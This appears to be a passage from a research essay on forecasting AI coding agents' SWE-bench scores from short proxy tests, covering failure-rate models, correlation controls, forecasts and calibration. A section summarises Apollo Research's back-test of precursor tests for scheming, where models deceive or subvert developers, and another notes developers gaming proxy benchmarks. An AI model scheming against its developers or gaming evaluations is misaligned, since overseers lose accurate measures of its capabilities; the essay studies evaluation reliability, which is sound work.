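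*k* can be below 1 even if an agent doesn't become less likely to fail as it works. Suppose every task has a constant failure rate, with a half-life of 30 minutes for half the tasks and five hours for the other half. The average success rate is then 56% at one hour and 41% at two. A single constant rate that gave 56% at one hour would give 31% at two. Success falls more slowly in the mixed group because the longer tasks that agents still complete are mostly the easier ones. Ord mentioned this possibility in 2025, and Zhao proves that a curve with *k* below 1 is compatible with failure rates that fall, stay constant or rise within each task.

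Repeated runs of the same task help because they show how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. In METR's repeated runs, Zhao found no evidence that failure rates fall during a task, and some signs that they rise for the leading models. Those signs are meaningful only if the start of a long task is as hard as a short task, and Zhao's arithmetic experiment shows that this can be false. To settle the question, evaluators would have to record whether each run is still correct at fixed points during the task.

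Kwa and colleagues note that tasks that take humans the same time vary widely in difficulty for AI models, so a sample with too many tasks that are easy for AI raises every model's estimated horizon. For the newest models, the main problem is a shortage of hard tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports an estimated horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The 95% interval is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model had nearly saturated METR's tasks.

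### A model with unequal steps

*Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling* (Ududec, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, offers a more flexible model. It divides a task into necessary steps, each with its own chance of success given that the earlier steps succeeded. The task's success rate is again the product of these chances.

Ududec rewrites the product as a sum. The surprisal of a step is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the chance of success, so a riskier step has a higher surprisal. For steps with success rates of 90%, 80% and 95%, the surprisals are 0.105, 0.223 and 0.051. They add up to 0.380, and *e*^−0.380 gives a success rate of 68%, the same as multiplying the three rates. Ududec assumes that the total surprisal grows roughly as a power of task length and fits

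ln(total surprisal) = model effect + *α* × ln(task length) + task effect.

The model effect is lower for better agents, and the task effect is higher for tasks that are hard for their length. If *α* is 1 and the task effects are equal, the failure rate is constant, as in Ord's model. If *α* is the same for every agent, the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, which would explain why both horizons double at the same rate.

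Ududec also wanted to explain two patterns in the errors of METR's fit. Some groups of models did unexpectedly well or badly on the same tasks, and some groups of tasks were unexpectedly easy or hard for the same models. The new fit removed the pattern among models but not the one among tasks. Ududec isn't sure why. Some tasks may share a skill that certain models lack, which a single number for each model can't represent. If so, anyone predicting SWE-bench scores would have a reason to measure several skills instead of one overall failure rate.

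### How agents beat the product

The models of Ord and Ududec assume the agent must get every step right, but a coding agent can often go back and fix an earlier mistake. Suppose the four repairs end with an integration test that exposes the mistake in half of the failed runs, and the agent then fixes 80% of those. Its success rate rises from 41% to 65%, which gives a residual of −0.46. Only corrections to earlier stages have this effect, because the agent can also retry within a stage during the short test, so the stage rate already includes that benefit.

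Agents in full runs can also use what they learned in earlier stages. In the two ChainSWE combinations where continuous work produced more complete chains, Jin and colleagues attribute the gain to useful context that correct earlier repairs left for the next bug. In the first half of SWE-Milestone runs, after some initial exploration, agents typically needed about 17% fewer turns per milestone than when starting fresh, probably because they already knew the project. Later, as errors accumulated, they needed more.

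Recovery from small mistakes was common even in early coding agents. *SWE-agent* (2024), which describes a scaffold of that name, reports that GPT-4 Turbo made at least one failed edit in 113 of the 286 tasks it solved. The scaffold checked each edit for basic errors and reported any failures to the model. The agent usually recovered, but its chances of recovering fell with each further failed edit. If a single failed edit had always ruined the task, the agent would have lost about 40% of its successes.

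Later models seem better at changing course after an action fails. In a sample of failed runs, Kwa and colleagues found that repeating failed actions was the main problem in 12 of 31 failures by GPT-4, but in only 2 of 32 by o1. The comparison is rough because o1 failed on harder tasks, and half of its failures came from giving up too early.

In SWE-Milestone, agents that ran tests a moderate amount scored highest. GPT-5.2-Codex rarely ran tests and Gemini 3.1 Pro ran them excessively, and both scored lower. The worst results came from agents that repeatedly edited the same files without testing them. These correlations are across different models, so they don't prove that more testing would have raised any one agent's score.

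When agents can return to earlier stages, Peng and colleagues recommend replacing the product of stage success rates with a simulation. Researchers would measure how often an agent moves from each project state to every other, including from a broken state back to a working one, and then simulate many full runs. For this, they would have to start some short tests from code that already contains a mistake and record whether the agent finds it.

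## Checking whether the narrow skill itself matters

A proxy test can predict SWE-bench scores well even if software repair doesn't depend on the skill being tested. Stronger models do better at nearly everything, so almost any test that separates strong models from weak ones may correlate with SWE-bench scores. To show that the skill itself matters, researchers can check whether, among models of equal general ability, those better at the skill score higher on SWE-bench. They can also change a model's skill level and see whether its SWE-bench score changes too.

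### Why almost every test correlates

Epoch AI compared how public benchmarks rank the same models and found a median Spearman correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A short test whose rank correlation with SWE-bench is 0.7 may therefore predict SWE-bench rankings no better than a benchmark picked at random.

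A wide range of models also raises these correlations. METR's time horizons, for example, cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and Epoch AI points out that models released so far apart would rank similarly on almost any benchmark.

Factor analysis measures how much of the variation in models' scores is shared across benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied it to 156 models and 10 benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance. General ability here means that factor, which makes a model good or bad at most benchmarks at once.

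### Holding general ability fixed

A partial correlation estimates how closely two scores agree among models with the same general ability. If *x* is the proxy score, *y* the target score and *g* general ability, then

partial correlation = (*r*ₓᵧ − *r*ₓ₉ × *r*ᵧ₉) / √((1 − *r*ₓ₉²)(1 − *r*ᵧ₉²)),

where *r*ₓᵧ is the correlation between proxy and target, *r*ₓ₉ the correlation between proxy and general ability, and *r*ᵧ₉ the correlation between target and general ability. (The subscript 9 stands for *g*.) The product *r*ₓ₉ × *r*ᵧ₉ is the correlation that the proxy and target would have if general ability were their only link.

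Suppose the proxy and target correlate at 0.90, and general ability correlates at 0.92 with the proxy and 0.93 with the target. General ability alone would produce a correlation of 0.92 × 0.93, or 0.856, between proxy and target. The observed correlation is only 0.044 higher. Dividing that difference by √((1 − 0.92²)(1 − 0.93²)), or 0.144, gives a partial correlation of about 0.31.

The proxy would add little to a prediction that already used general ability. With a standard deviation of 15 points in the target scores, predictions would typically be off by 6.5 points using the proxy alone, 5.5 using general ability alone and 5.2 using both.

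A partial correlation is also hard to estimate precisely when all three correlations are high. With 20 models, the 95% interval for the partial correlation of 0.31 runs from about −0.17 to 0.67, and we would need about 80 models for an 80% chance of detecting it. If the proxy's correlation with general ability were 0.88 instead of 0.92, the partial correlation would be 0.47, and if it were 0.95, the partial correlation would be 0.14. Even the adaptability test, which has a correlation of 0.95 with SWE-bench, would have a partial correlation of only 0.15 if both scores had a correlation of 0.97 with general ability.

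The measure of general ability can bias the result in several ways:

- Noise in the measure makes the correction too small. If the index in the example had a reliability of 0.95, correcting for its noise would lower the partial correlation from 0.31 to about zero.
- An index that includes the target benchmark makes the correction too large, because it removes part of the target itself. Epoch AI's general index includes SWE-bench Verified, so researchers should recalculate it without that benchmark.
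- The narrow skill may be one of the causes of general ability. If making fewer slips helps a model on every benchmark, holding general ability fixed hides some of the skill's real effect.

*SkillEval* (2026), a method for estimating models' separate skills, shows how much the choice of control matters. Its skill estimates had an average partial correlation of 0.35 with accuracy on new questions about the same skills, controlling for each model's overall accuracy. Shuffling the skill labels on those questions within each benchmark only reduced the average to 0.22. Controlling for accuracy on each benchmark gave 0.135 with the real labels and −0.02 with the shuffled ones. Controlling for accuracy on 38 subtasks left a correlation of only 0.021. The estimates therefore carried some information beyond general ability, but almost none beyond the subtask scores.

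*Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) uses a related measure, the semi-partial correlation, which removes general ability from the target but not from the proxy. In the invented example it would be 0.12 instead of 0.31, so the two measures aren't directly comparable. Such a check was necessary because one of the paper's creative-writing benchmarks correlated 0.87 with MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning.

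### When the reason for the correlation matters

A developer who wants to rank new models similar to the calibration models can use a proxy without knowing why it works. The ranking will still be useful if general ability raises both the proxy score and the benchmark score in the new models too. PACE's picture puzzles could be a reasonable way to predict SWE-bench scores for such models, even if agents never use visual skills to repair software.

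Why a proxy predicts the target score matters if someone wants to improve that score by training the narrow skill, or treats a low proxy score as evidence that an agent can't do dangerous work. It also matters for models with uneven skills. A model trained heavily on programming may repair software much better than its general ability suggests, and a proxy that measures only general ability will underestimate that model.

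Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares models' scores on a general index with their scores on versions based only on software or mathematics benchmarks. Most generations of Claude scored higher on the software version than on the general one. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that Epoch AI calculates these versions by keeping its existing estimates of each benchmark's difficulty and re-estimating only the model's ability. If a model has a software score of 160 and a general score of 155, it does as well on software benchmarks as a typical model with a general score of 160. A proxy that predicted the difference between a model's software and general scores would add information that the general index lacks.

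Principal component analysis can find such patterns across all the benchmarks at once. Its first component is the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models, and each later component captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounted for about half the variance, and the benchmarks that contributed most to it all had positive weights. The second component had positive weights on several agent benchmarks and negative weights on tests of vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, and GPT-5 scored lowest. The second component was only borderline significant, and Epoch AI had to estimate many missing scores before the analysis.

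Epoch AI considers two explanations for the common factor in benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on apparently unrelated tasks. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that do everything. Current benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. A proxy that worked only because developers trained many skills together would stop working for a developer who trained just one of them. Epoch AI regards the second component of the scores as weak evidence for the contingent world.

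### Forecasts from general scores and release dates

The baseline for a narrow test is a prediction from public benchmark scores. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) introduced a way to use those scores in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They collected results for 77 models from 21 families on standard tests such as MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval. The first principal component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance in scores, and the first three for about 97%. These three roughly represented general ability, reasoning and programming.

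"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" extracted principal components from models' scores on standard benchmarks, then predicted a harder benchmark by fitting a weighted sum of those components to the logit of each model's score. Using only models at about the level of GPT-3.5 or below, it predicted GPT-4's performance on two sets of agent tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard. Programming ability was important in the fit, so researchers should compare a new coding proxy with inexpensive existing programming tests as well as with a general capability index.

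Pimpale and colleagues extended this approach to forecast the best score at a given date, starting from either a model's release date or the computing power used to train it. Some of their methods predicted the benchmark score directly. Others first predicted a measure of general ability, either the first principal component or the Elo rating, and used that to predict the benchmark score.

They tested the methods on 38 models and six benchmarks, always using earlier models to predict the scores of later ones. The table shows the root-mean-square error for the leading models, in percentage points. This measure gives large errors more weight than the mean absolute error does.

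| Intermediate measure | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| First principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The forecast that used release date and the first principal component did best, though each test period contained few leading models. Using a model's actual general score instead of a forecast of it, and including models that were not leaders, gave errors of 6.8 points with the first component and 8.0 with Elo. These errors are the harder standard for a narrow proxy to beat, because a new model usually gets a general score soon after release. But none of the six benchmarks required an agent, so the backtest doesn't measure how well the method predicts SWE-bench.

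The SWE-bench forecast used results from 17 models, all run in one simple scaffold with a command line, a Python shell and a file editor. Each run was limited to 50 messages and 2 million tokens. The forecast predicted Elo from release date, then SWE-bench Verified score from Elo. It used Elo because nearly every leading model had a rating. A separate forecast also included public results from more elaborate scaffolds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% in the simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one.

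The February 2025 forecasts for January 2026 were 54% with a simple scaffold and 87% with the best scaffolds. Several leading models had published scores of 80% to 81% around that time, so the best-scaffold forecast was about 6 points too high. The simple-scaffold forecast was much too low. In February 2026, eight models scored between 70.8% and 76.8% in a minimal scaffold, 17 to 23 points above the forecast. *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 66.0% for GPT-5 in the general-purpose scaffold SWE-agent. Neither scaffold matches the one in the forecast, but Pimpale and colleagues had warned of a gap in this direction. Almost all their data came from models that predated training to reason at length before answering.

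They also expected the best score to reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had scored 93.9%. The forecast date was close, although part of that score may come from repairs the model had memorised.

A forecast based on release date gives the same score to every model released on the same day, so a proxy could rank those models better. But beating the higher forecast's 6-point error isn't enough to show that a narrow skill matters, because a general test run on the actual model might also beat it.

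### Predicting success one task at a time

The scaffold is a second alternative explanation for a high or low score. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, estimate the contributions of model and scaffold separately, using item response theory, a method from educational testing. Their formula is

logit(chance of success) = model ability + scaffold ability − task difficulty.

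For example, a model with ability 1.2 in a scaffold with ability 0.3 has a logit of 1.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 1.0 on a task of difficulty 0.5, or a 73% chance of success. In a scaffold with ability −0.2, the same model's chance is 62%. Because the same model often appears in several scaffolds and the same scaffold with several models, the researchers can estimate both abilities from public results and predict how combinations that nobody has run would perform.

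The measure of accuracy is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Prediction | Benchmark | Simple baseline | Ge and colleagues' method | Fit that includes the test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New combination of known model and scaffold | SWE-bench Verified | 0.852 | 0.930 | 0.949 |
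| New combination of known model and scaffold | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.839 | 0.923 | 0.935 |
| New tasks | SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
| New benchmark | SWE-bench Pro | 0.571 | 0.696 | 0.913 |

For new combinations, the baseline reaches 0.852 using only how often other agents solved each task, so most of the accuracy comes from knowing which tasks are hard. For new tasks, the method estimates difficulty from the issue, the human-written fix, the tests and the project's code. Predictions for a whole new benchmark are much less accurate.

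The formula can also reduce the number of tasks to run. For 30 held-out combinations on SWE-bench Verified, its initial ability estimate was off by 0.79 logits on average, about the difference between a 50% and a 69% chance of success. Without this estimate, it took about ten randomly chosen tasks to reach the same accuracy. The advantage had disappeared after about 40 tasks.

Ge and colleagues assume that a scaffold helps every model by the same amount on the logit scale. This assumption fits their data well on average, but it can fail badly for a model trained with a particular scaffold. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment, Devstral-2's 32-point lead over a fine-tuned Qwen3-32B fell to half a point in the scaffold used to train the Qwen model. On the logit scale, the lead shrank from about 1.3 to 0.02, but under Ge and colleagues' assumption it would have stayed roughly constant.

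The method also can't predict scores for a completely new model, because it has no estimate of that model's ability. A proxy test could supply one, but it would be worth running only if its estimate were better than one from a general index or a few well-chosen SWE-bench tasks.

### Training on short tasks and testing on longer ones

All the comparisons so far use models that differ in many ways. A training experiment can change one skill in a single model, which gives much stronger evidence about whether that skill affects the benchmark score. A control copy of the model should receive the same amount of training on something else, because extra training of almost any kind could raise the score.

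In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, on chains of school mathematics problems in which each answer determined a number in the next problem. If the first answer was someone's pay, for example, the next problem might use ten times that amount as the price of a wallet. The model received a reward only for a correct final answer. Training began with single problems and moved in stages to chains of five.

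Before this training, the model solved 82.8% of single problems. The table shows its accuracy on chains before staged training, the product formula's prediction, and its accuracy after staged training. For chains of three, the accuracy after training comes from a model that had trained only on chains of up to three.

| Problems in the chain | Predicted from single problems | Before training | After staged training |
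|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68.5% | 35.1% | 58.5% |
| 3 | 56.7% | 20.1% | 37.8% |
| 4 | 47.0% | 6.7% | 18.8% |
| 5 | 38.9% | 3.6% | 9.8% |

The model did far worse on chains than its single-problem accuracy predicted. Part of the shortfall may come from the awkward numbers that chaining produces, but the controls suggest that chaining is also a skill that training can improve. Training only on single problems raised accuracy on chains of two to just 39.4% and didn't help with longer chains. Training only on chains of five, or on a random mixture of lengths, didn't help either, so the order of training was important.

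The gains also carried over to problems that weren't chains of shorter ones. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, equivalent to fewer than two extra problems out of 30. Motwani and colleagues also report improvements on logic puzzles and long documents. These results show transfer beyond longer versions of the training task, but they don't show transfer to agents that edit and run code.

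Other experiments have produced conflicting results on how well training on short tasks carries over even to longer versions of the same task. In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) built tasks that had the same decision rules and differed only in the number of actions required. Training on the longer tasks was unstable, partly because the model had trouble finding successful sequences of actions and learning which actions had led to success. Models trained on shorter versions did better on the long ones.

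*State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) found much less transfer. After training on four-step tasks, Qwen3-1.7B completed all of them, but only 25% of eight-step tasks and none of the 16-step ones. Before training, it had completed no tasks of either longer length. Its earlier mistakes can't fully explain the failures, because even when it was given the correct earlier steps, its accuracy after step four was 69% on eight-step tasks and 50% on 16-step ones. Longer tasks also gave it more material to keep track of, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of steps.

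The difference may come from how the models learned. Qwen3-1.7B learned from correct examples, so it didn't have to discover successful sequences itself, and shortening the tasks removed the later steps it needed to see. When a model learns by trial and error, shorter tasks can let it succeed often enough to learn.

Training on command-line work is closer to software repair. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compared agents trained on records of different lengths. Agents trained on short records weren't persistent enough, while those trained on very long ones kept acting unnecessarily. Training on all the short records and then half of the long ones gave more reliable agents than training on the full set of long records. This suggests that training can change persistence and that more persistence isn't always better. But long records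 also contain more examples of checking work, correcting mistakes and switching strategies, so the gain can't be credited to persistence alone.

### Helping an agent recognise the right file

Researchers can also test a skill by helping an agent with it during a run. To find where such help might matter, Kim, Wang and colleagues compared 16,758 agent runs with the human repairs. For each failed run, they used their method, TRAJEVAL, to identify the stage where the agent departed from the human repair. The table shows the results for a strong and a weak model on SWE-bench Verified with SWE-agent.

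| Where the run went wrong | GPT-5 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Didn't open enough of the right files | 6.7% | 41.1% |
| Opened the files but missed the right functions | 4.3% | 11.1% |
| Saw the functions but edited other code | 20.9% | 2.4% |
| Edited the right functions but wrote a wrong patch | 68.1% | 45.5% |

GPT-5 failed to find the right files in only about 11 of its 163 classified failures. Even if it had found the files and repaired the fault in all of them, its score would have risen by only about 2 points. Qwen3-8B failed this way about 104 times, so the same improvement would have raised its score by about 21 points. A test of file-finding could therefore separate weak agents from strong ones but still be almost useless for comparing strong agents.

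How much the skill matters also depends on the benchmark. On PolyBench Verified, which covers four programming languages, 60% of GPT-5's failures happened before it had seen the right functions, compared with 11% on SWE-bench Verified. The classification uses the human repair as its reference, so it can misclassify an agent that was working on a valid repair elsewhere in the code.

In the experiment, whenever GPT-5 opened a file that the human repair had changed, the software displayed a message that the file was relevant. GPT-5's score rose by 4.6 points, from 66.0% to 70.6%, which is unlikely to be chance (*p* < 0.001). This is direct evidence that help with recognising the right file can improve software repair. It doesn't test searching, because the agent had to open the file before it got the message. The experiment also didn't include a neutral message for comparison, so we can't tell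 whether any encouragement would have had a similar effect.

That version needs the human repair, so it can't help with a new fault. Another version instead confirmed a file if at least three of six other models had opened it. With this version, GPT-5 solved 39 tasks it had previously failed and failed 24 it had previously solved, a net gain of 3.0 points (*p* = 0.08). Only about half of the confirmations were correct, which may explain some of the losses.

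Some agents also seem to fail because they don't keep a good solution after finding it, a skill that earlier proxy tests mostly miss. In 29% of 914 failures where agents edited the right functions, the agent made at least three attempts to edit the right file, but none survived in the final patch. In another 11%, the agent wrote something close to the human repair and later overwrote or damaged it. Five of those patches had matched the human repair exactly, and all five passed the tests when the researchers restored them. In a short test of this skill, researchers could give an agent a working program, ask it to check the program again, and record whether the program still works afterward.

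None of these experiments trains a single coding skill and then measures the effect on SWE-bench. To do this, researchers could train copies of one model on finding files, writing tests or keeping working solutions, and train a control copy for the same amount of time on unrelated material. They could then run every copy on SWE-bench in the same scaffold, and on general benchmarks, to see whether any gain was specific to software. With the typical run-to-run noise on SWE-bench Verified, detecting a 3-point difference between two trained models would take about four runs of each. The researchers would also need to repeat the training several times, because copies trained the same way can score differently.

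## Using a prediction and knowing when it has expired

How accurate a prediction has to be depends on the decision it will support. The fitted formula can go out of date even if the proxy test does not change.

### How much accuracy each use needs

Screening checkpoints requires the least accurate predictions. Bowyer and colleagues point out that a developer would ideally run dozens of benchmarks on every checkpoint, but that this uses computing power that could go into training and delays changes based on the results. In the earlier example of 20 checkpoints, asking each one a hundred short questions and then running SWE-bench Verified on the three with the highest predicted scores would cost $1,805 instead of $11,900. The screen works if one of those three is the best checkpoint or nearly as good, even if every prediction is too low by the same amount.

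Ranking finished models is harder because their scores are often close. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted missing benchmark scores from known ones, they ordered 83.8% of all pairs of models correctly and 92.1% of pairs at least five points apart. These figures are medians across benchmarks, so they can't be combined exactly, but they suggest that only about 56% of pairs less than five points apart were ordered correctly, compared with 50% from guessing. A proxy can produce a shortlist, but full runs should decide between the models on it.

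Forecasting a score requires a prediction interval narrower than the score difference that matters to the user. Using a prediction to trigger a safety measure is the most demanding use, because an error near the threshold can change whether the measure is triggered.

### Misses and false alarms

Suppose a company has promised extra security for any model that reaches 60% on a target benchmark. It raises an alarm when a model's predicted score is 60% or higher. The scores below are invented.

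| Model | Predicted score | Actual score | Alarm? | Reached 60%? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35 | 31 | No | No | Correct |
| B | 44 | 48 | No | No | Correct |
| C | 52 | 63 | No | Yes | Miss |
| D | 57 | 54 | No | No | Correct |
| E | 58 | 66 | No | Yes | Miss |
| F | 62 | 57 | Yes | No | False alarm |
| G | 68 | 71 | Yes | Yes | Correct |
| H | 75 | 73 | Yes | Yes | Correct |

There was no alarm for two of the four models that reached 60%, a miss rate of 50%. There was an alarm for one of the four models that stayed below 60%, a false-alarm rate of 25%. Yet the predictions look good by the usual measures, with a correlation of 0.90 and a mean absolute error of 5 points.

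Lowering the alarm level to a predicted score of 50% would catch all four models but add one more false alarm (model D). If prediction errors are roughly normal, average zero and have a standard deviation of 6 points, an alarm set about 10 points (1.64 × 6) below the threshold catches 95% of the models that score exactly at the threshold. The extra false alarms do little harm if an alarm only leads to a full run, but a lot if it stops a release.

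Miss rates are hard to measure because few models will have crossed a new threshold. Catching four models out of four is compatible with a true miss rate as high as 53%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, evaluators would need to catch 59 out of 59.

### Apollo's back-test

The main evidence on using precursor tests as alarms comes from outside programming. *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) describes Apollo Research's back-test of its precursor tests for scheming, which here means a model deceiving or subverting developers or users in pursuit of a conflicting goal.

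In May 2024, Apollo's researchers wrote precursor tests for reasoning about oneself and for keeping track of what someone else knows. In December 2024, they published tests of scheming itself, in which a model discovers that its assigned goal conflicts with what its developers or users want. Every test had easy, medium and hard versions, with fewer hints at each harder level. For the back-test, they ran each of 22 models 100 times on each evaluation. With 100 runs, the standard error of a success rate is at most 5 percentage points, so noise is unlikely to be the main reason for the poor results.

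The researchers tried a 10 × 10 grid of threshold pairs at each difficulty level, looking for pairs that would have worked as an alarm. Some pairs produced few misses, but often only because hardly any model could have crossed the scheming threshold, as with a precursor threshold of 0.32 and a scheming threshold of 0.85. Many pairs with a precursor threshold at or above the scheming threshold produced misses. Straight-line fits also explained little of the variation in scheming scores.

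The easy precursor tests were somewhat useful predictors, while the hard ones were neutral or misleading. Even this overstates how useful the tests would have been in 2024, when nobody could have known which difficulty level would predict best.

Apollo Research gives two main reasons. First, the hard precursor tests often depended on a single unexpected insight, and very capable models that missed it scored zero. A model can therefore keep failing such a test long after it has acquired the ability the test was meant to precede. Second, the scheming tests measured a mixture of ability and inclination, so a model that is able to scheme may not do so when tested.

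The correlations with general ability fit this explanation. Precursor scores correlated strongly with an index of general intelligence (0.82), while scheming scores had a weaker correlation (0.41) that was not statistically significant. If general ability were the only link between the two sets of scores, their expected correlation would be 0.82 × 0.41, or 0.34, and precursor scores would explain about 11% of the variation in scheming scores.

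The researchers describe the work as less rigorous than a published paper. Both sets of tests could be much better, and other precursor tests may not have the same problems. They still consider the approach clearly too unreliable for high-stakes decisions, and they recommend measuring the ability of interest directly wherever possible.

Coding proxies should do better than this, because SWE-bench gives an agent an explicit task and scores mostly reflect whether the agent can complete it. But they can have the same design problems. Models that repair software well will score zero on a hard item that depends on one trick, and a threshold chosen after seeing the results will look better than it is. Proxy scores can also depend on what a model is inclined to do, as GPT-5.5's set-shifting scores with and without advice showed.

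### A proxy at its ceiling

Once the best models all score near 100% on a proxy, the formula predicts nearly the same target score for each of them, however much they differ. This shows up as proxy scores bunching together while target scores keep spreading out, with the strongest models scoring higher than predicted.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measure how saturated a benchmark is. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap and call the result *R*. Their saturation index, *e*^(−*R*²), is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with its standard error. By this measure, nearly half of 60 language-model benchmarks were saturated, and older ones were more likely to be.

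The index depends heavily on how the noise is calculated. Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of items with its square root to stop very large benchmarks from dominating the comparison. Suppose a proxy has 400 items and the top five models score between 94% and 97% on it. With the square root, the standard error is 6.5 points and the index is 0.81, which counts as high saturation. With all 400 items, the standard error is 1.5 points and the index is about 0.01, which counts as low. For a single proxy with independently generated items, the full count is better than the square root. Repeating the test on the top models is better still, because it measures the noise directly.

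The remedy for saturation is to add longer or harder items, which is easy when a program generates them. Researchers then have to run the calibration models on the new items and refit the prediction, because a score of 60 on the harder version isn't equivalent to a 60 on the old one. Keeping the items secret may not delay saturation much. Akhtar and colleagues found little benefit from private test sets, though only four of their 60 benchmarks had one.

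### Training on the proxy

In *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, the blogger shash42 argues that developers and models eventually find the simplest way to raise a benchmark score, and that this has repeatedly not required the ability people thought the benchmark measured. Proxy tests generated by a program are especially vulnerable to this, because the same program can also produce unlimited training material.

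In the earlier six-model example, the fitted line was 5.9 + 0.73 × proxy score. If a developer trains a model on puzzles like those in the proxy test and raises its proxy score by 20 points without making it better at repairing software, its predicted benchmark score rises by almost 15 points while its actual score stays the same.

Signs of this include a jump in the proxy score with no gain on related tests, a lower score on a reworded version of the same test, and predictions that are consistently too high for one developer's models. A jump alone isn't proof, since training on a narrow skill can produce real gains elsewhere, as Motwani and colleagues found with chained mathematics problems. Running the full target benchmark can show whether the gain is real. To reduce the risk, researchers can keep some versions of the proxy test private and replace them regularly, refitting the prediction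 model each time.

Choosing a checkpoint by its proxy score can cause a milder form of the same problem, even without any training on the proxy. If 20 checkpoints are equally good, the highest proxy score will typically be about 1.9 standard deviations above the average by chance. A developer who uses that score to predict the checkpoint's benchmark score will usually predict too high. Predicting from a second run of the proxy on the chosen checkpoint, with fresh items, removes this bias.

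### Models unlike the calibration set

The comparison by Zhang and colleagues shows how much accuracy predictions lose when new models are better than the ones used for fitting. The table gives the average error over their 19 benchmarks, in percentage points, when the models were split at random and when a fit on the weakest half was used to predict the strongest 30%.

| Method | Random split | Predicting stronger models |
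|---|---|---|
| Average of 50 random questions | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression on 50 random questions | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Regression on the best of 10,000 random sets | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Average with a correction from other models | 3.3 | 4.0 |

Compared with the plain average, regression nearly halved the error for familiar models but almost tripled it for stronger ones. Regression relies on the 50 answers relating to the full score in the same way for new models as for old ones. The error tended to be larger when a new model's pattern of right and wrong answers was less like those of the calibration models. Adding more questions barely helped regression. With 200 questions, it was still off by 11.1 points for the stronger models, while the plain average was off by 2.0.

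The corrected average in the last row is more reliable. It uses other models' results to predict how the new model will do on each unanswered question, then adjusts for how wrong such predictions were on the questions the new model did answer. If the predictions are poor, the estimate moves towards the plain average.

When a prediction from a narrow proxy stops being reliable, the proxy's own results can't be averaged to estimate the benchmark score, because its items (running sums, for example) are not a sample of the benchmark. The nearest equivalent is to run a random sample of real tasks. Fifty tasks from SWE-bench Verified would cost about $60 at Claude Sonnet 4.5's prices and give an estimate with a standard error of about 6 points, even for an unusual model.

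A few direct results on a new model also improve a prediction made from other benchmarks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted scores for 27 newly released models, fitting their method only on models released earlier. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score for the new model, 4.8 with five, and 2.6 with ten. The ten-score figure understates the error because known scores count as errors of zero.

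Errors varied about 40-fold across the 84 models in that study, so an average error can hide a badly predicted model. Cao (2026), in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, found a similar problem in a tool that predicts from an agent's first steps whether it will succeed at a SWE-bench Verified task. Cao tested the tool on ten models, each time excluding the tested model from the training data. There was no evidence of large differences across most models, but two problems persisted. The tool was about 14 points overconfident when it predicted success for GPT-5 mini, and about 11 points overconfident when it predicted failure for Claude Opus 4.6. A fixed confidence threshold that was safe for most of the models would therefore have been unsafe for these two.

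Some signs that a prediction may be unreliable are visible before a full run. The proxy score may lie outside the calibration range, or the model may be strong on one short test and weak on another even though the calibration models did equally well on both. Different prediction methods may also disagree. Zeng and Papailiopoulos combined such disagreement with measures of how well the existing data covered each model and benchmark. The 20% of predictions that looked safest by these criteria had a median error of 1.8 points, compared with 4.6 for all predictions.

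When a prediction has expired, the remedy is to run the target benchmark in full and add the result to the calibration set. Song and colleagues likewise recommend refreshing PACE's calibration models periodically. Pimpale and colleagues' simple-scaffold forecast shows how quickly a calibration set can become outdated, since it was fitted mostly to models that predated long reasoning.

### New scaffolds

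A better scaffold can raise the target score without changing the proxy score. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an extreme example from cybersecurity. In the original test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the software flaws of one type. With a new scaffold, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when given several attempts.

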